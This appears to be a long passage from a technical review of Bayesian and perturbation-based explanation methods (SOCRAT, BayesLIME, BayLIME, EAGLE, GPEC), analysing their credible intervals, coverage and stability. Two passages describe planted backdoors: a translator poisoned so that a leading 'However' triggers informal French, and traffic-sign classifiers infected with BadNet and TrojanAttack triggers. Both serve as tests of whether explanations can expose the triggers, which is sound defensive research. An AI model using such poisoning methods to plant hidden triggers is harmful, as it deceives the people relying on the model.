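In 2017, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SOCRAT on the CMU dictionary, which gives the pronunciations of about 130,000 English words as strings of phonemes, or speech sounds. The entry for "vowels" is V AW1 AH0 L Z. The letters were the input tokens and the phonemes the output tokens. To perturb a word, they picked random dictionary words within an edit distance of 2, meaning at most two single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions. One such word for "vowels" is "towels", which loses the letter v and the phoneme V but keeps the rest.

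They then chose 100 words at random, marked by hand which letters go with which phonemes, and compared SOCRAT's links with their own. One of their measures was the *alignment error rate*. If the hand-made alignment has G links, the method proposes A links and C links appear in both, the rate is

1 − 2C/(A + G),

provided that all the hand-made links count equally.

SOCRAT is at a disadvantage on this measure because it produces groups rather than pairs. Suppose the hand-made alignment of "vowels" links v to V, both o and w to AW1, e to AH0, l to L and s to Z. If every letter-sound pair within a group counts as a link, a division that groups o, w and e with AW1 and AH0 and gets everything else right implies nine links. These include all six correct links, but the error rate is still 1 − 12/15, or 0.2.

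SOCRAT's error rate with the robust partition, which accounts for the half-widths, was ten percentage points higher than that of a statistical aligner trained on the whole dictionary. This is a good result because SOCRAT uses only words similar to the one it explains.

It is less clear whether the uncertainty estimates helped. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tried two older ways of dividing the graph, Dhillon's coclustering and the biclustering of Kluger and colleagues, which use only the means. Their text gives the ten-point gap for the robust version but no figures for the other two. Even a clear lead over these methods would not show that the uncertainty estimates helped, because both also have a different objective from SOCRAT's partition. A fairer comparison would be SOCRAT's own partition with Γ = 0, which ignores the half-widths and changes nothing else. The bands around the curves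 in their plot show the variation over five repetitions of the experiment, not credible intervals for the influences.

Hand-made alignments are also an imperfect standard for influence. Removing the final e from "hate" gives "hat" and changes the vowel from EY1 to AE1, so the e influences EY1. Someone aligning the word by hand would probably link EY1 to the a alone, and a method that correctly found the influence of the e would score lower.

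### A planted link between "However" and *tu*

For another test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola biased an English-French translator. They took about 6,000 pairs of sentences in which the French was informal, for example because it used *tu* for "you", and put "However" at the start of each English sentence. They added a million pairs without "however" and trained the translator on the mixture.

The translator turned "However, you might think this is good" into a clumsy French sentence beginning *Tu peux penser*. SOCRAT's graph showed a strong link from "However" to *tu* and *peux*, and no link from "you" to the second *tu*. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed "However", the translator switched to the formal register. The translator's attention scores, which measure how heavily it weights each input word when producing each output word, also pointed to "However".

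Removing "However" took a single query and is the best evidence here that the translator had learned the planted habit. The graph is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which word to remove, but the paper shows it for only one sentence from this translator. An investigator could find out how often SOCRAT reports such links by mistake by running it on the same sentences with a translator trained on clean data.

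The experiment also can't test the estimated size of the influence or its interval, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola knew what they had put in the training data but not whether the translator had learned a weight of 3 or 9. If *tu* appeared in every translation that kept "However", separation would make the estimated weight depend heavily on the prior, as it did for the copied name.

### Known slopes and backdoor triggers

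BayesLIME and BayLIME, which use Bayesian linear regression, had tests of their own by 2021. Slack and colleagues wrote a function of two numbers, x and y, with different slopes in each quarter of the plane:

| Region | Value of the function |
|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | 0.3x + 0.2y |
| x > 0, y ≤ 0 | 0.2x − 0.1y |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −x − 0.05y |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | −0.8x + 0.2y |

The correct explanation for each point was the pair of slopes in its own region. In a plot of the total error of BayesLIME's two estimates against the width of its widest credible interval, narrower intervals went with smaller errors.

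This is encouraging, but it does not show that 95% intervals contain the true slopes 95% of the time. Near a boundary, they can miss almost every time. For example, the correct slope for x is 0.3 at a point just to the right of x = 0 and far above y = 0. If the perturbations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around that point and are weighted equally, about half of them land where the slope is −0.8. The best-fit slope is then about −0.25, which has the wrong sign. With 10,000 perturbations, the interval would be about −0.25 ± 0.01. Slack and colleagues do not say which points they explained, so their plot does not show how often this happens.

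Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on image classifiers with a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that makes a classifier give a wrong label whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. They infected two traffic-sign classifiers with attacks called BadNet and TrojanAttack, and used 500 attacked images. A good explanation should highlight the trigger. Each method could highlight as many pixels as the trigger contained, and its score was the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger, divided by their combined area.

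BayLIME's prior came from NeuralCleanse, a program that searches for the smallest pattern able to trigger a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues blurred the pattern it found, so that nearby pixels also received some prior importance, and set the prior's precision λ to the number of traffic sign classes.

| Method | Average score on BadNet | Average score on TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
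| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The gains over LIME are small. Because the highlighted area and the trigger are the same size, a score of 0.385 means that LIME found about 56% of the trigger's pixels, and 0.406 means about 58%. For TrojanAttack, the figures are 75% and 78%. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the average scores.

The BadNet result shows that a prior can help without being exactly right. NeuralCleanse missed the trigger completely, but its pattern was close by. On a separate measure of distance to the trigger, where lower is better, NeuralCleanse scored 0.121, BayLIME 0.178 and LIME 0.212. All these scores depend only on which pixels had the highest estimated weights, not on BayLIME's posterior variances. Zhao and colleagues leave the use of BayLIME's "posterior confidence" to future work.

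Chugh and colleagues' experiments on EAGLE do not include known weights. They measure how far the posterior shrinks, but EAGLE's V does not depend on the black-box model's answers, so the same perturbations would get the same score even if those answers were random numbers.

### Planted rules and exact word effects

Two more recent audits study *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, built 86 test cases with planted logical rules, such as one in which either of two triggers is enough to change the decision. Removing one word at a time makes both triggers appear unimportant when both are present, because removing either leaves the decision unchanged.

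Delaunay compared KernelSHAP on probabilities with KernelSHAP on log-odds. On rules where either trigger was enough, the log-odds version recovered the interaction between the triggers in 89.3–100% of cases, and the probability version in 57.1–82.1%. Delaunay attributes the difference to saturation, where one trigger pushes the probability so close to 1 that the other can hardly raise it further. On rules that required both triggers, the two versions performed about equally well.

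These results support using log-odds for influences on very confident models. But KernelSHAP on log-odds is a linear regression, unlike SOCRAT's surrogate. The recovery rates also measure how often the method found the right interaction, not how often an interval contained its true size.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) comes closer to testing coverage. Brom computed exact coalition games for single decisions, which use the model's answers for every combination of the input's words. Each word's effect can be calculated from these answers without sampling error, so estimated intervals can be checked against it. One of the models, Jev, is available only through a service that rounds probabilities to two decimals. Under that rounding, none of the methods Brom tried gave calibrated intervals for a word's effect, although measures of interaction could still detect redundant evidence.

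Rounding can easily distort a surrogate's estimates. If removing a word lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.996, the log-odds fall by 1.4, but the service reports 1.00 both times. A linear surrogate would then estimate zero effect with zero error, and its interval would shrink around zero. Repeating the query would return the same rounded number. When the reported probability is 0.99, the true log-odds could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, whereas at 0.50 they are within 0.02 of zero.

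Brom's exact values are effects in a coalition game, which generally differ from logistic weights. No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how often credible intervals for logistic token weights contain values known in advance.

### Counting coverage with known logistic weights

Such an experiment would take little compute, because a short program can serve as the black-box model. The investigator takes the rows of ones and zeros from real perturbations of a sentence, so that "looked" and "forward" still tend to disappear together and "they" is still rarely missing. For each row, the program adds up chosen weights and a constant, converts the sum to a probability, and draws a yes or no with that probability. The investigator fits the regression, checks which 95% intervals contain the chosen weights, and repeats this 1,000 times with new draws. This would measure coverage with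 a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

For a single token, we can calculate the answer without a simulation. The table uses the earlier example of the copied name. All 50 perturbations keep the name, the surrogate has no constant term, and the prior is centred on zero with variance 4. The surrogate is correct in every row.

| True weight | Probability that the name appears | Coverage of Laplace intervals | Coverage of exact posterior intervals |
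|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 94% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0% | 0% |

When the true weight is 6, there is an 88% chance that all 50 translations contain the name. If they do, the exact interval is 2.6 to 6.4, which contains 6, but the Laplace interval ends at 5.7. Any translation without the name moves both intervals lower. When the true weight is 8, no set of outcomes can produce an interval that reaches it, because the prior makes such a large weight too improbable.

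The investigator should choose the true weights in two ways. Drawing them from the prior checks the software, because 95% intervals from the exact posterior must then contain the true weights 95% of the time on average. Setting them to values that real tokens might have, including some very large ones, checks whether the prior is suitable.

Experiments should also report coverage separately for strong and weak influences. Suppose a graph has 90 edges, 85 of them with a true weight of zero. If the 95% intervals cover 97% of the zeros but only 60% of the five strong weights, overall coverage is 94.9%, almost exactly the target.

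The investigator can then add an interaction to the program. Suppose the program labels a message "urgent" if it contains "fire" or "smoke", and follows this rule 95% of the time. The log-odds of "urgent" are −2.94 when both words are missing and +2.94 otherwise. The original message contains both words, so removing only one has no effect. But when "smoke" is missing, removing "fire" lowers the log-odds by 5.89.

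If each word is kept half the time, an additive surrogate with a constant has a best-fit weight of 4.42 for each word. With 10,000 perturbations and a nearly flat prior, the Laplace interval would be about 4.42 ± 0.18, which excludes both of the word's actual effects, 0 and 5.89. In large samples, the interval would cover 4.42 only about 88% of the time, because the Laplace formula underestimates the variance here. The sandwich covariance would restore 95% coverage, but the interval would still exclude both actual effects.

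An experiment with interactions therefore needs to count coverage separately for the best-fit weight and for the effect of removing a word from the original message. It also needs more than one sample size, since with 100 perturbations the interval would run from roughly 2.6 to 6.3 and would often contain 5.89 only because it was wide.

A short program is much simpler than a language model. A real model can be made additive so that its weights are known exactly, but Brom found that this lowered a decision model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. For a model with fixed decoding, the investigator could instead use the exact best-fit weights from all 512 deletions of a nine-token sentence, if those weights are finite. The investigator could then draw many random samples of 100 from the 512 answers, with replacement, and count how often the resulting intervals contain those weights.

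## Tests of whether the intervals cover the right value and repeat

The main tests of credible intervals on real models use linear surrogates. Slack and colleagues compared BayesLIME's intervals with the results of a much larger fit, and BayLIME and EAGLE measured how well repeated explanations agree. An investigator can run the same tests on SOCRAT's logistic regression, but the published percentages do not apply to it, because a linear surrogate has an error variance term that reflects poor fit and a logistic surrogate does not.

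### Coverage of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues explained the predictions of random forests on COMPAS and on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications. They also explained neural networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), using 20 regions of each image as the features. For each prediction, they computed 95% credible intervals from 100 perturbations. They then fitted the same surrogate to 10,000 perturbations and counted how often the new weights fell inside those intervals.

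| Data | BayesLIME coverage (%) | BayesSHAP coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet: corn | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet: broccoli | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet: French bulldog | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet: scuba diver | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| MNIST: digit 1 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| MNIST: digit 2 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| MNIST: digit 3 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST: digit 4 | 97.2 | 90.1 |
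| MNIST: digit 5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| MNIST: digit 6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| MNIST: digit 7 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

Slack and colleagues call both BayesLIME and BayesSHAP well calibrated. That is fair for BayesLIME, whose coverage runs from 91.4% to 97.2%, but generous for BayesSHAP. Their text gives 89.2% as BayesSHAP's lowest coverage, but their table shows 87.9% for COMPAS. Those intervals miss the right value 12.1% of the time, more than twice the 5% expected of 95% intervals.

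The reference weights also contain sampling error. They use 100 times as many perturbations, so their standard deviation is a tenth as large. This error would lower the coverage of a perfect interval only from 95% to 94.9%.

The bigger problem is that the test cannot detect errors shared by the small and large fits, because the "truth" comes from the same surrogate fitted to more data. In "It is not untrue", removing either negation always flips the reply, but a linear surrogate with a constant term gives both negations weights near zero, whether it is fitted to 100 perturbations or 10,000. Its intervals would still pass this test with about 95% coverage. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to capture a classifier that is highly non-linear near the input.

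The test can show whether the intervals have the right width for the best-fit weights. BayesLIME assumes that a perturbation with half the distance weight has twice the error variance. A real classifier's errors may not follow this pattern, in which case coverage can stay above or below 95% no matter how many perturbations the investigator uses. This may explain some of the low figures in the table.

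BayesLIME also has a prior for the error variance, which consists of a guess, σ₀², and the number of observations the guess is worth, n₀. Both are normally close to zero. When Slack and colleagues tried 25 combinations on images of the digit 4, coverage ranged from 72.2% to 100%. The formula for the estimated variance explains why:

(n₀σ₀² + ns²)/(n₀ + n).

With 100 perturbations and n₀ = 100, a guess near zero halves the estimated variance and makes the intervals about 30% narrower. This combination gave the 72.2% coverage. A guess of 100 is far too large for scores between 0 and 1, and makes the intervals so wide that they almost always cover the right value. Nine of the 25 combinations gave 100% coverage, which is also a calibration failure because the intervals are much wider than they need to be.

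SOCRAT's prior on the weights can cause similar problems to a prior on an error variance, which SOCRAT lacks, and it also makes this test harder to run. For the name that the translator always copies, with a prior variance of 4, the Laplace interval is 2.1 to 5.7 after 50 perturbations that keep the name. After 10,000, the posterior peaks at about 8.5. This would count as a miss, but 8.5 is no better as a "true" weight than 3.91 was, because only the prior keeps the estimate from growing further. Investigators should therefore restrict this test to weights with finite best-fit values, or compare predicted probabilities instead.

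### How many more perturbations an interval needs

Slack and colleagues use a first batch of S perturbations to predict how many more an explanation will require. They call this number *perturbations-to-go*. It is the total from the formula given earlier, minus the perturbations already run:

G = 4s²/(w̄(W/1.96)²) − S,

for a 95% interval, with s² and w̄ estimated from the first batch. The 4 appears because a token that is present half the time has a variance of 1/4. (For d tokens and no constant, the exact factor is 4d/(d + 1), or 3.6 for nine tokens. The proof puts the number of perturbations where d belongs, so the formula asks for slightly too many.)

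The paper describes W as the width of the interval, but the proof sets W/1.96 equal to the standard deviation of a weight, so W is the half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end. In the earlier example, with s² = 0.04 and w̄ = 0.5, an investigator who had run 200 perturbations needed about 290 more for an interval of ±0.05, which has a full width of 0.1. Entering W = 0.1 instead of 0.05 gives a total of 123 perturbations, so the investigator would stop at 200 with an interval 0.16 wide.

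To test the formula, Slack and colleagues explained 100 images of the digit 4. They started with 200 perturbations per image, computed G for six target widths, ran the recommended number of perturbations, and measured the resulting intervals, whose widths closely matched the targets. The number of perturbations per image ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones, so a fixed number would have been more than some images needed and far too few for others.

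For a logistic weight, the investigator can use the interval from the first batch to estimate how many perturbations a narrower interval would need, as long as no combination of token and outcome is absent or very rare. The 95% interval for "class" was 3.58 ± 1.14 after 100 perturbations. Narrowing it to ±0.5 would take about 100 × (1.14/0.5)², or 520, perturbations in total.

### Focused sampling

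When queries are expensive, an investigator can choose perturbations that should be more informative than random ones. Slack and colleagues call their method *focused sampling*. It fits BayesLIME to a small first batch and then repeats four steps:

1. Generate a pool of candidate perturbations without querying the black-box model.
2. Compute how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each candidate z. This predictive variance is (zᵀVz + 1)s²·n/(n − 2), where V is the posterior covariance apart from the error variance.
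3. Draw a batch at random, giving each candidate a probability proportional to exp(variance/τ), where τ is an adjustable temperature.
4. Query the black-box model on the batch and refit the surrogate to all the data.

At a temperature of τ = 0.01, a candidate with a predictive variance of 0.06 is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to be chosen as one with a variance of 0.04. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

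On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling converged within a couple of hundred queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000. Slack and colleagues measured convergence by the probability density of the surrogate's error at zero, P(ε = 0). That density is roughly 0.4/s, so it measures how closely the surrogate fits the perturbations, not how accurate its weights are.

In a second, more convincing check, Slack and colleagues measured the total absolute difference between each explanation's weights and those from 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling reduced this difference to 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. After about 1,000 queries, the difference was around 0.06, so they found no sign that focused sampling converges to a different explanation. This check did not measure the coverage of intervals from focused samples.

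Slack and colleagues also report that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP explanations are 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and KernelSHAP. They measured instability as the largest ratio of the change in an explanation to the change in the input, among inputs close to the original. Only the Bayesian methods used focused sampling in this comparison. BayesLIME's estimates equal LIME's when both use the same perturbations and distance weights, so the improvement probably comes from the choice of perturbations rather than the credible intervals.

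### A study with masked digits

Slack and colleagues also tested explanations on 31 students and researchers with computer science backgrounds. They generated explanations for 15 correctly classified MNIST images, using between about 3 and 3,200 perturbations. For each image, they chose the LIME explanation with the best fit and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0). They then hid the regions that the chosen explanation ranked as most important and asked participants to name the digit, which should be harder when the explanation is better.

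Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's regions hidden and 25.7% of the time with LIME's. The paper gives a p-value of 0.028 and a standard error of 0.003 for each rate, but these cannot both be right. Standard errors that small would put the rates about 12 standard errors apart and make the p-value practically zero. A p-value of 0.028 implies standard errors of nearly two percentage points, so the advantage is less certain than the error rates suggest.

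The task tested whether P(ε = 0) is better than LIME's measure of fit for choosing among explanations. Participants did not have to read or use a credible interval. One possible reason for the result is that a surrogate with 20 weights can fit three perturbations almost perfectly, so choosing by fit alone may favour explanations based on too little data. The regions that people need to recognize a digit may also differ from the ones the classifier uses.

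### When repeated explanations agree

Even with perfect coverage, one run's 95% interval contains the estimate from a second run only about 83% of the time. Both runs have sampling error, so the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either estimate's. For "class", whose standard error was 0.58, the estimates from two runs of 100 perturbations would differ by more than 1.6 in about 1 of every 20 pairs.

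Slack and colleagues compared one BayesLIME interval with repeated LIME runs on two artificial functions, one linear and one wavy. They ran LIME 1,000 times with 25 perturbations and again with 250. LIME's estimates varied more with fewer perturbations and on the wavy function, and BayesLIME's interval was widest with 25 perturbations on the wavy function. An investigator can run the same check on SOCRAT if it is practical to make many queries. When the prior is weak, the standard deviation across repeated runs should be close to the posterior standard deviation. If it is much larger, the intervals are too narrow.

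BayLIME uses a prior to make repeated explanations more alike. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 when all runs rank the features identically. For R runs and d features, it is

W = 12S/(R²(d³ − d)).

S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank over the runs and the average total. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, three runs rank the same two features first and second, but one run reverses the other two. The rank totals are 3, 6, 11 and 10, so S is 41 and W is 0.91. The reversed features have weights of only about 0.01, while the top two have weights of about 0.2 and −0.15. Because W falls as much for this harmless reversal as for a reversal of the top two, Zhao and colleagues also use a measure that weights each feature's changes in rank by its importance.

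"BayLIME: Bayesian Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations" repeated each explanation 200 times on predictions of Boston house prices. With fewer than 200 perturbations, LIME's repeated explanations agreed very little with each other. BayLIME with a non-informative prior was indistinguishable from LIME. Informative priors, taken from LIME explanations of similar houses, increased agreement, and giving the prior more weight increased it further.

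A simple calculation shows where the extra agreement comes from. Suppose a surrogate has one token, which m perturbations keep, and the prior counts as much as c perturbations. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, the estimate varies between runs with standard deviation

σ√m/(c + m).

When m is close to zero, every run returns the prior mean, so the runs agree almost perfectly despite having little evidence. As m grows, more sampling noise enters the estimate, and the runs vary most when m equals c. Beyond that, the noise averages out and agreement improves again. Zhao and colleagues found a dip in agreement like this in one of their plots and attribute it to the same tension between a fixed prior and noisy data.

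Suppose the token's true weight is 0.3, the prior mean is −0.1, c is 20 and σ is 0.2. With five perturbations that keep the token, an estimate from the data alone averages 0.3 and has a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. BayLIME's estimate varies only a fifth as much, with a standard deviation of 0.018, but it averages −0.02, which has the wrong sign.

Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". "Robustly" refers to another of their experiments, in which informative priors also made explanations less sensitive to the width of LIME's distance weighting. They argue that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, but that a prior is evidence like any other, so discarding it without a sound reason would be unwise. They would leave out a prior that was proven untrustworthy.

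This is a reasonable defence of using priors, but it doesn't help someone who has a bad prior and no proof of it. Comparing the prior mean with an estimate from the data alone would sometimes provide that proof. In the example above, the two differ by 0.4, more than four times the data estimate's standard deviation.

A good prior can improve accuracy as well as agreement. Zhao and colleagues took priors from Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's internal gradients to find important parts of an image. They removed the highest-ranked regions one by one and recorded how quickly the network's probability for its original label fell. They also tested adding the regions back. BayLIME did better than LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM with roughly 100 to 400 perturbations. Its lead over LIME shrank as the number of perturbations grew, because the prior had less influence.

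In logistic regression, a weight's estimate can be identical across runs while the weight remains very uncertain. For the copied name, every run with 50 perturbations that keep the name gives exactly the same estimate, although the weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.91.

### EAGLE's stability and precision

EAGLE scores each candidate by w(z)·zᵀVz, which includes the candidate's distance weight. Focused sampling ignores that weight when choosing candidates. Chugh and colleagues started EAGLE with 10 random perturbations, then repeatedly took the 10 highest-scoring candidates from a pool of 1,000, up to a total of 500 queries. They explained 50 inputs from each of six datasets.

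Agreement between runs was measured with the *Jaccard similarity* of their top five features, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two runs share four of their top five features, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/7, or 0.43.

The comparison included UnRAvEL, which *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) had proposed as a more stable alternative to LIME and BayLIME. UnRAvEL chooses perturbations with a Gaussian process, a model that can fit curves and gives an uncertainty estimate at every point. Each new perturbation has to be close to the original input plus a random offset that shrinks over time, and it has to fall where the Gaussian process is uncertain.

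| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | BayLIME | UnRAvEL | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.501 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.332 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.276 | 0.822 |
| Magic telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.648 | 0.427 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.720 | 0.148 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.739 | 0.099 | 0.825 |

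EAGLE was more stable than the other four methods on every dataset, though its small lead on COMPAS could be due to chance. Two further methods each beat EAGLE on one dataset. Tilia, which uses a decision tree as the surrogate, scored 0.834 on COMPAS, and GLIME, which draws its perturbations closer to the input, scored 0.920 on ImageNet. Even with focused sampling, BayesLIME was slightly less stable than LIME on three of the four tabular datasets and only marginally more stable on the fourth, Adult Income.

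UnRAvEL was far less stable than LIME, although Saini and Prasad report the opposite. Prasad also helped develop EAGLE, so unfamiliarity with UnRAvEL is unlikely to explain the difference. Such rankings seem to depend heavily on the datasets and settings. DLIME's scores are another reason for caution. It replaces random perturbations with a fixed procedure and should repeat almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.12 to 0.41 on the tabular datasets.

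To measure precision, Chugh and colleagues use *D-efficiency*:

(|V₀|/|Vₜ|)^(1/d),

where V₀ and Vₜ are the covariance matrices before and after t queries, apart from the error variance, and the bars denote determinants. It shows by what factor the variance has shrunk, averaged over all directions in the space of weights. After 500 queries, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times that of BayesLIME and BayLIME. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so this corresponds to intervals about 18% narrower, provided that the error variance is the same. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match BayesLIME's D-efficiency at 500.

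These savings matter most when queries are slow. On COMPAS, where the black-box model is a fast random forest, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds to produce an explanation with 500 queries, compared with 14.6 seconds for BayesLIME and 0.11 for LIME. When queries are this fast, running LIME or BayesLIME with many more random perturbations would probably narrow the intervals in less time.

A high D-efficiency does not show that the intervals are right. Chugh and colleagues found that it rose steadily as they strengthened the prior, which requires no extra queries. With the strongest prior they tried, the signs and rankings of the features had become less consistent between runs on three of the four tabular datasets. EAGLE's coverage remains unmeasured. The 10,000-perturbation test would be a good start if the large fit uses ordinary random perturbations, because EAGLE's selection of perturbations can change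 the best-fit weights.

### Uncertainty near a complicated decision boundary

An explanation can have a narrow interval and be identical on every run, yet change completely for an almost identical input. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis from a classifier. If the classifier's *decision boundary*, which separates inputs with different predicted labels, is very jagged nearby, cholesterol may be the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other.

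GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty) estimates how well the explanations of other inputs predict the explanation of a new one. It samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them along the boundary, which are longer when the boundary is jagged. It treats two inputs as similar if the boundary points near one are a short distance along the boundary from those near the other. A Gaussian process then uses these similarities to compute the uncertainty.

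With only one other explained input, a similarity of r on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise of variance v in its explanation, the uncertainty is

1 − r²/(1 + v).

If r is 0.9 and there is no noise, the uncertainty is 0.19. If a more jagged boundary lowers r to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.75. Noise also raises the uncertainty. GPEC can take v from BayesLIME's posterior variance, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be combined.

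Hill and colleagues tested GPEC on an artificial classifier whose boundary oscillates faster towards the centre. GPEC's uncertainty was highest there, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's were nearly the same everywhere. A poor linear fit should widen BayesLIME's intervals. One likely reason they were not much wider near the centre is that its perturbations cover a much larger area than the oscillations, so the surrogate fits about equally well wherever it is centred.

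Hill and colleagues also trained classifiers with increasing *regularization*, a penalty or adjustment that makes a model simpler, and checked whether the average uncertainty fell. On census data, GPEC's fell from 1.573 to 1.158, while BayesSHAP's stayed at 0.037 and BayesLIME's only fell from 0.097 to 0.095. On German Credit, BayesLIME's fell from 0.085 to 0.045, although the paper describes its tabular results as relatively flat. With the strongest penalty on MNIST, the uncertainty of all three methods fell by about two thirds. The uncertainty estimates from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP therefore sometimes reflect a model's complexity, perhaps because a linear surrogate can fit a simpler model more easily.

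This experiment tests whether uncertainty falls when it should, not whether intervals contain the right value 95% of the time. GPEC also needs distances between inputs and points on a boundary, which sentences don't directly provide. For a translation, an investigator could instead explain a few close paraphrases. If "class" had a weight of 3.6 in the original sentence and 0.5 in a paraphrase, with narrow intervals around both, it would be a mistake to assume the first weight applies to similar sentences.

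## Use on translation systems and large language models

After testing SOCRAT on the pronunciation dictionary, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied it to three translators and a dialogue system without knowing how any of them worked. They show only a few explanations from each system, so these cases illustrate what an influence graph can suggest but give little evidence of how often it is right.

### Three translators and one sentence

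To test SOCRAT, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had Azure, a neural translation model and a native German speaker translate "Students said they looked forward to his class" and 100 perturbed versions of it into German. The three translations of the original sentence differed, but SOCRAT mostly grouped the tokens around the same two phrases in all three.

The influences were higher overall for the human than for the machines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the human's translations were more coherent, perhaps because the human translated the sentences in context while the machines translated each one separately. If so, the human's intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats the outcomes as independent once the surviving tokens are known. A person who settles on *Unterricht* early and keeps using it provides less information than 100 separate decisions would.

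Higher weights can also reflect more predictable wording. If removing "class" lowers the probability of *Unterricht* from 0.9 to 0.1, the weight is 4.4, less than half the 9.2 for the earlier fall from 0.99 to 0.01. So "class" tends to have a lower weight in a translation system that sometimes produces *Kurs* instead, even if the word is just as important to the translation.

For the neural model, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also divided the attention scores for one test sentence into groups. They found much the same structure as in SOCRAT's graph, although SOCRAT gave less weight to function words such as "to" and "for". SOCRAT traced a placeholder for an unknown word in the translation to "appeals".

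This agreement is weak evidence that the influences are right. Almost any sensible method will link English words to their German equivalents, and even a bilingual dictionary would produce much of the same pattern. Attention is also a doubtful standard. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) recount a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that attention often correlates weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention scores can lead to similar predictions. Attention scores are not in log-odds either, so they cannot show whether an influence of 3 should have been 5, or whether its interval was too narrow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use attention only for "qualitative evaluation".

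### A weak dialogue system

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately used a mediocre dialogue system. They trained a small network on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles and did not tune it. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but some seemed apt, such as "I don't know" in reply to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" and "No, thanks" in reply to "Can I get you two a cocktail?"

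SOCRAT's graph for the first reply, based on 50 perturbations, showed little influence from any word except "What" and "you". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that the system was using only part of the question and had probably memorized which replies go with which question words. The attention scores were consistent with this conclusion.

That diagnosis is plausible, but it depends on the other words having no influence, which is hard to establish with 50 perturbations. With a constant term and a flat prior, the narrowest 95% interval is about ±1.1, so a word that triples the odds of "know" could have an interval that reaches zero. If "know" appears in 90% of the replies whatever the question, the interval is at least ±1.8. Showing that a word does not matter is therefore especially hard when a system gives stock answers. A quicker test would be to keep "What" and "you", replace the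 rest of the question with something unrelated, and see whether the reply changes.

### Gender in French translations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Azure to translate English sentences that do not indicate anyone's gender into French, which often requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. Azure tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors, and people described as "smart" or "talented". It used feminine forms for dancers and people described as "charming" or "compassionate".

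The graphs linked "charming" to *danseuse* (a female dancer) and "doctor" to *ce* (the masculine "this"). A plural sentence that required no choice of gender had much weaker links between its parts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think grammar does not explain the strong links. That is right for "charming", because an adjective should not determine whether a dancer is a man or a woman. But grammar alone could produce the link from "doctor" to *ce*, because *ce* has to agree with *médecin*, a noun that is traditionally masculine even when the doctor is a woman.

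Changing only "charming" to "talented" would test the more suspicious link directly. If *danseuse* became *danseur*, the adjective must have affected the choice. The regression weight is harder to interpret because it averages over the autoencoder's replacements for "charming". If the autoencoder often substituted "compassionate", which also attracts feminine forms, the weight would understate the stereotype.

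### What changes with large language models

A prompt for a large language model may contain several documents and thousands of tokens. Estimates of 3,000 token influences from 300 queries would depend almost entirely on the prior. The usual solution is to estimate one influence per sentence. At 20 tokens per sentence, the prompt has 150 sentences, which is still many for 300 queries because, by Cover's counting argument, 150 weights have an even chance of fitting 300 coin tosses perfectly. If the prompt is instead divided into 12 paragraphs with one influence each, 300 queries could narrow the intervals to about ±0.45 at best.

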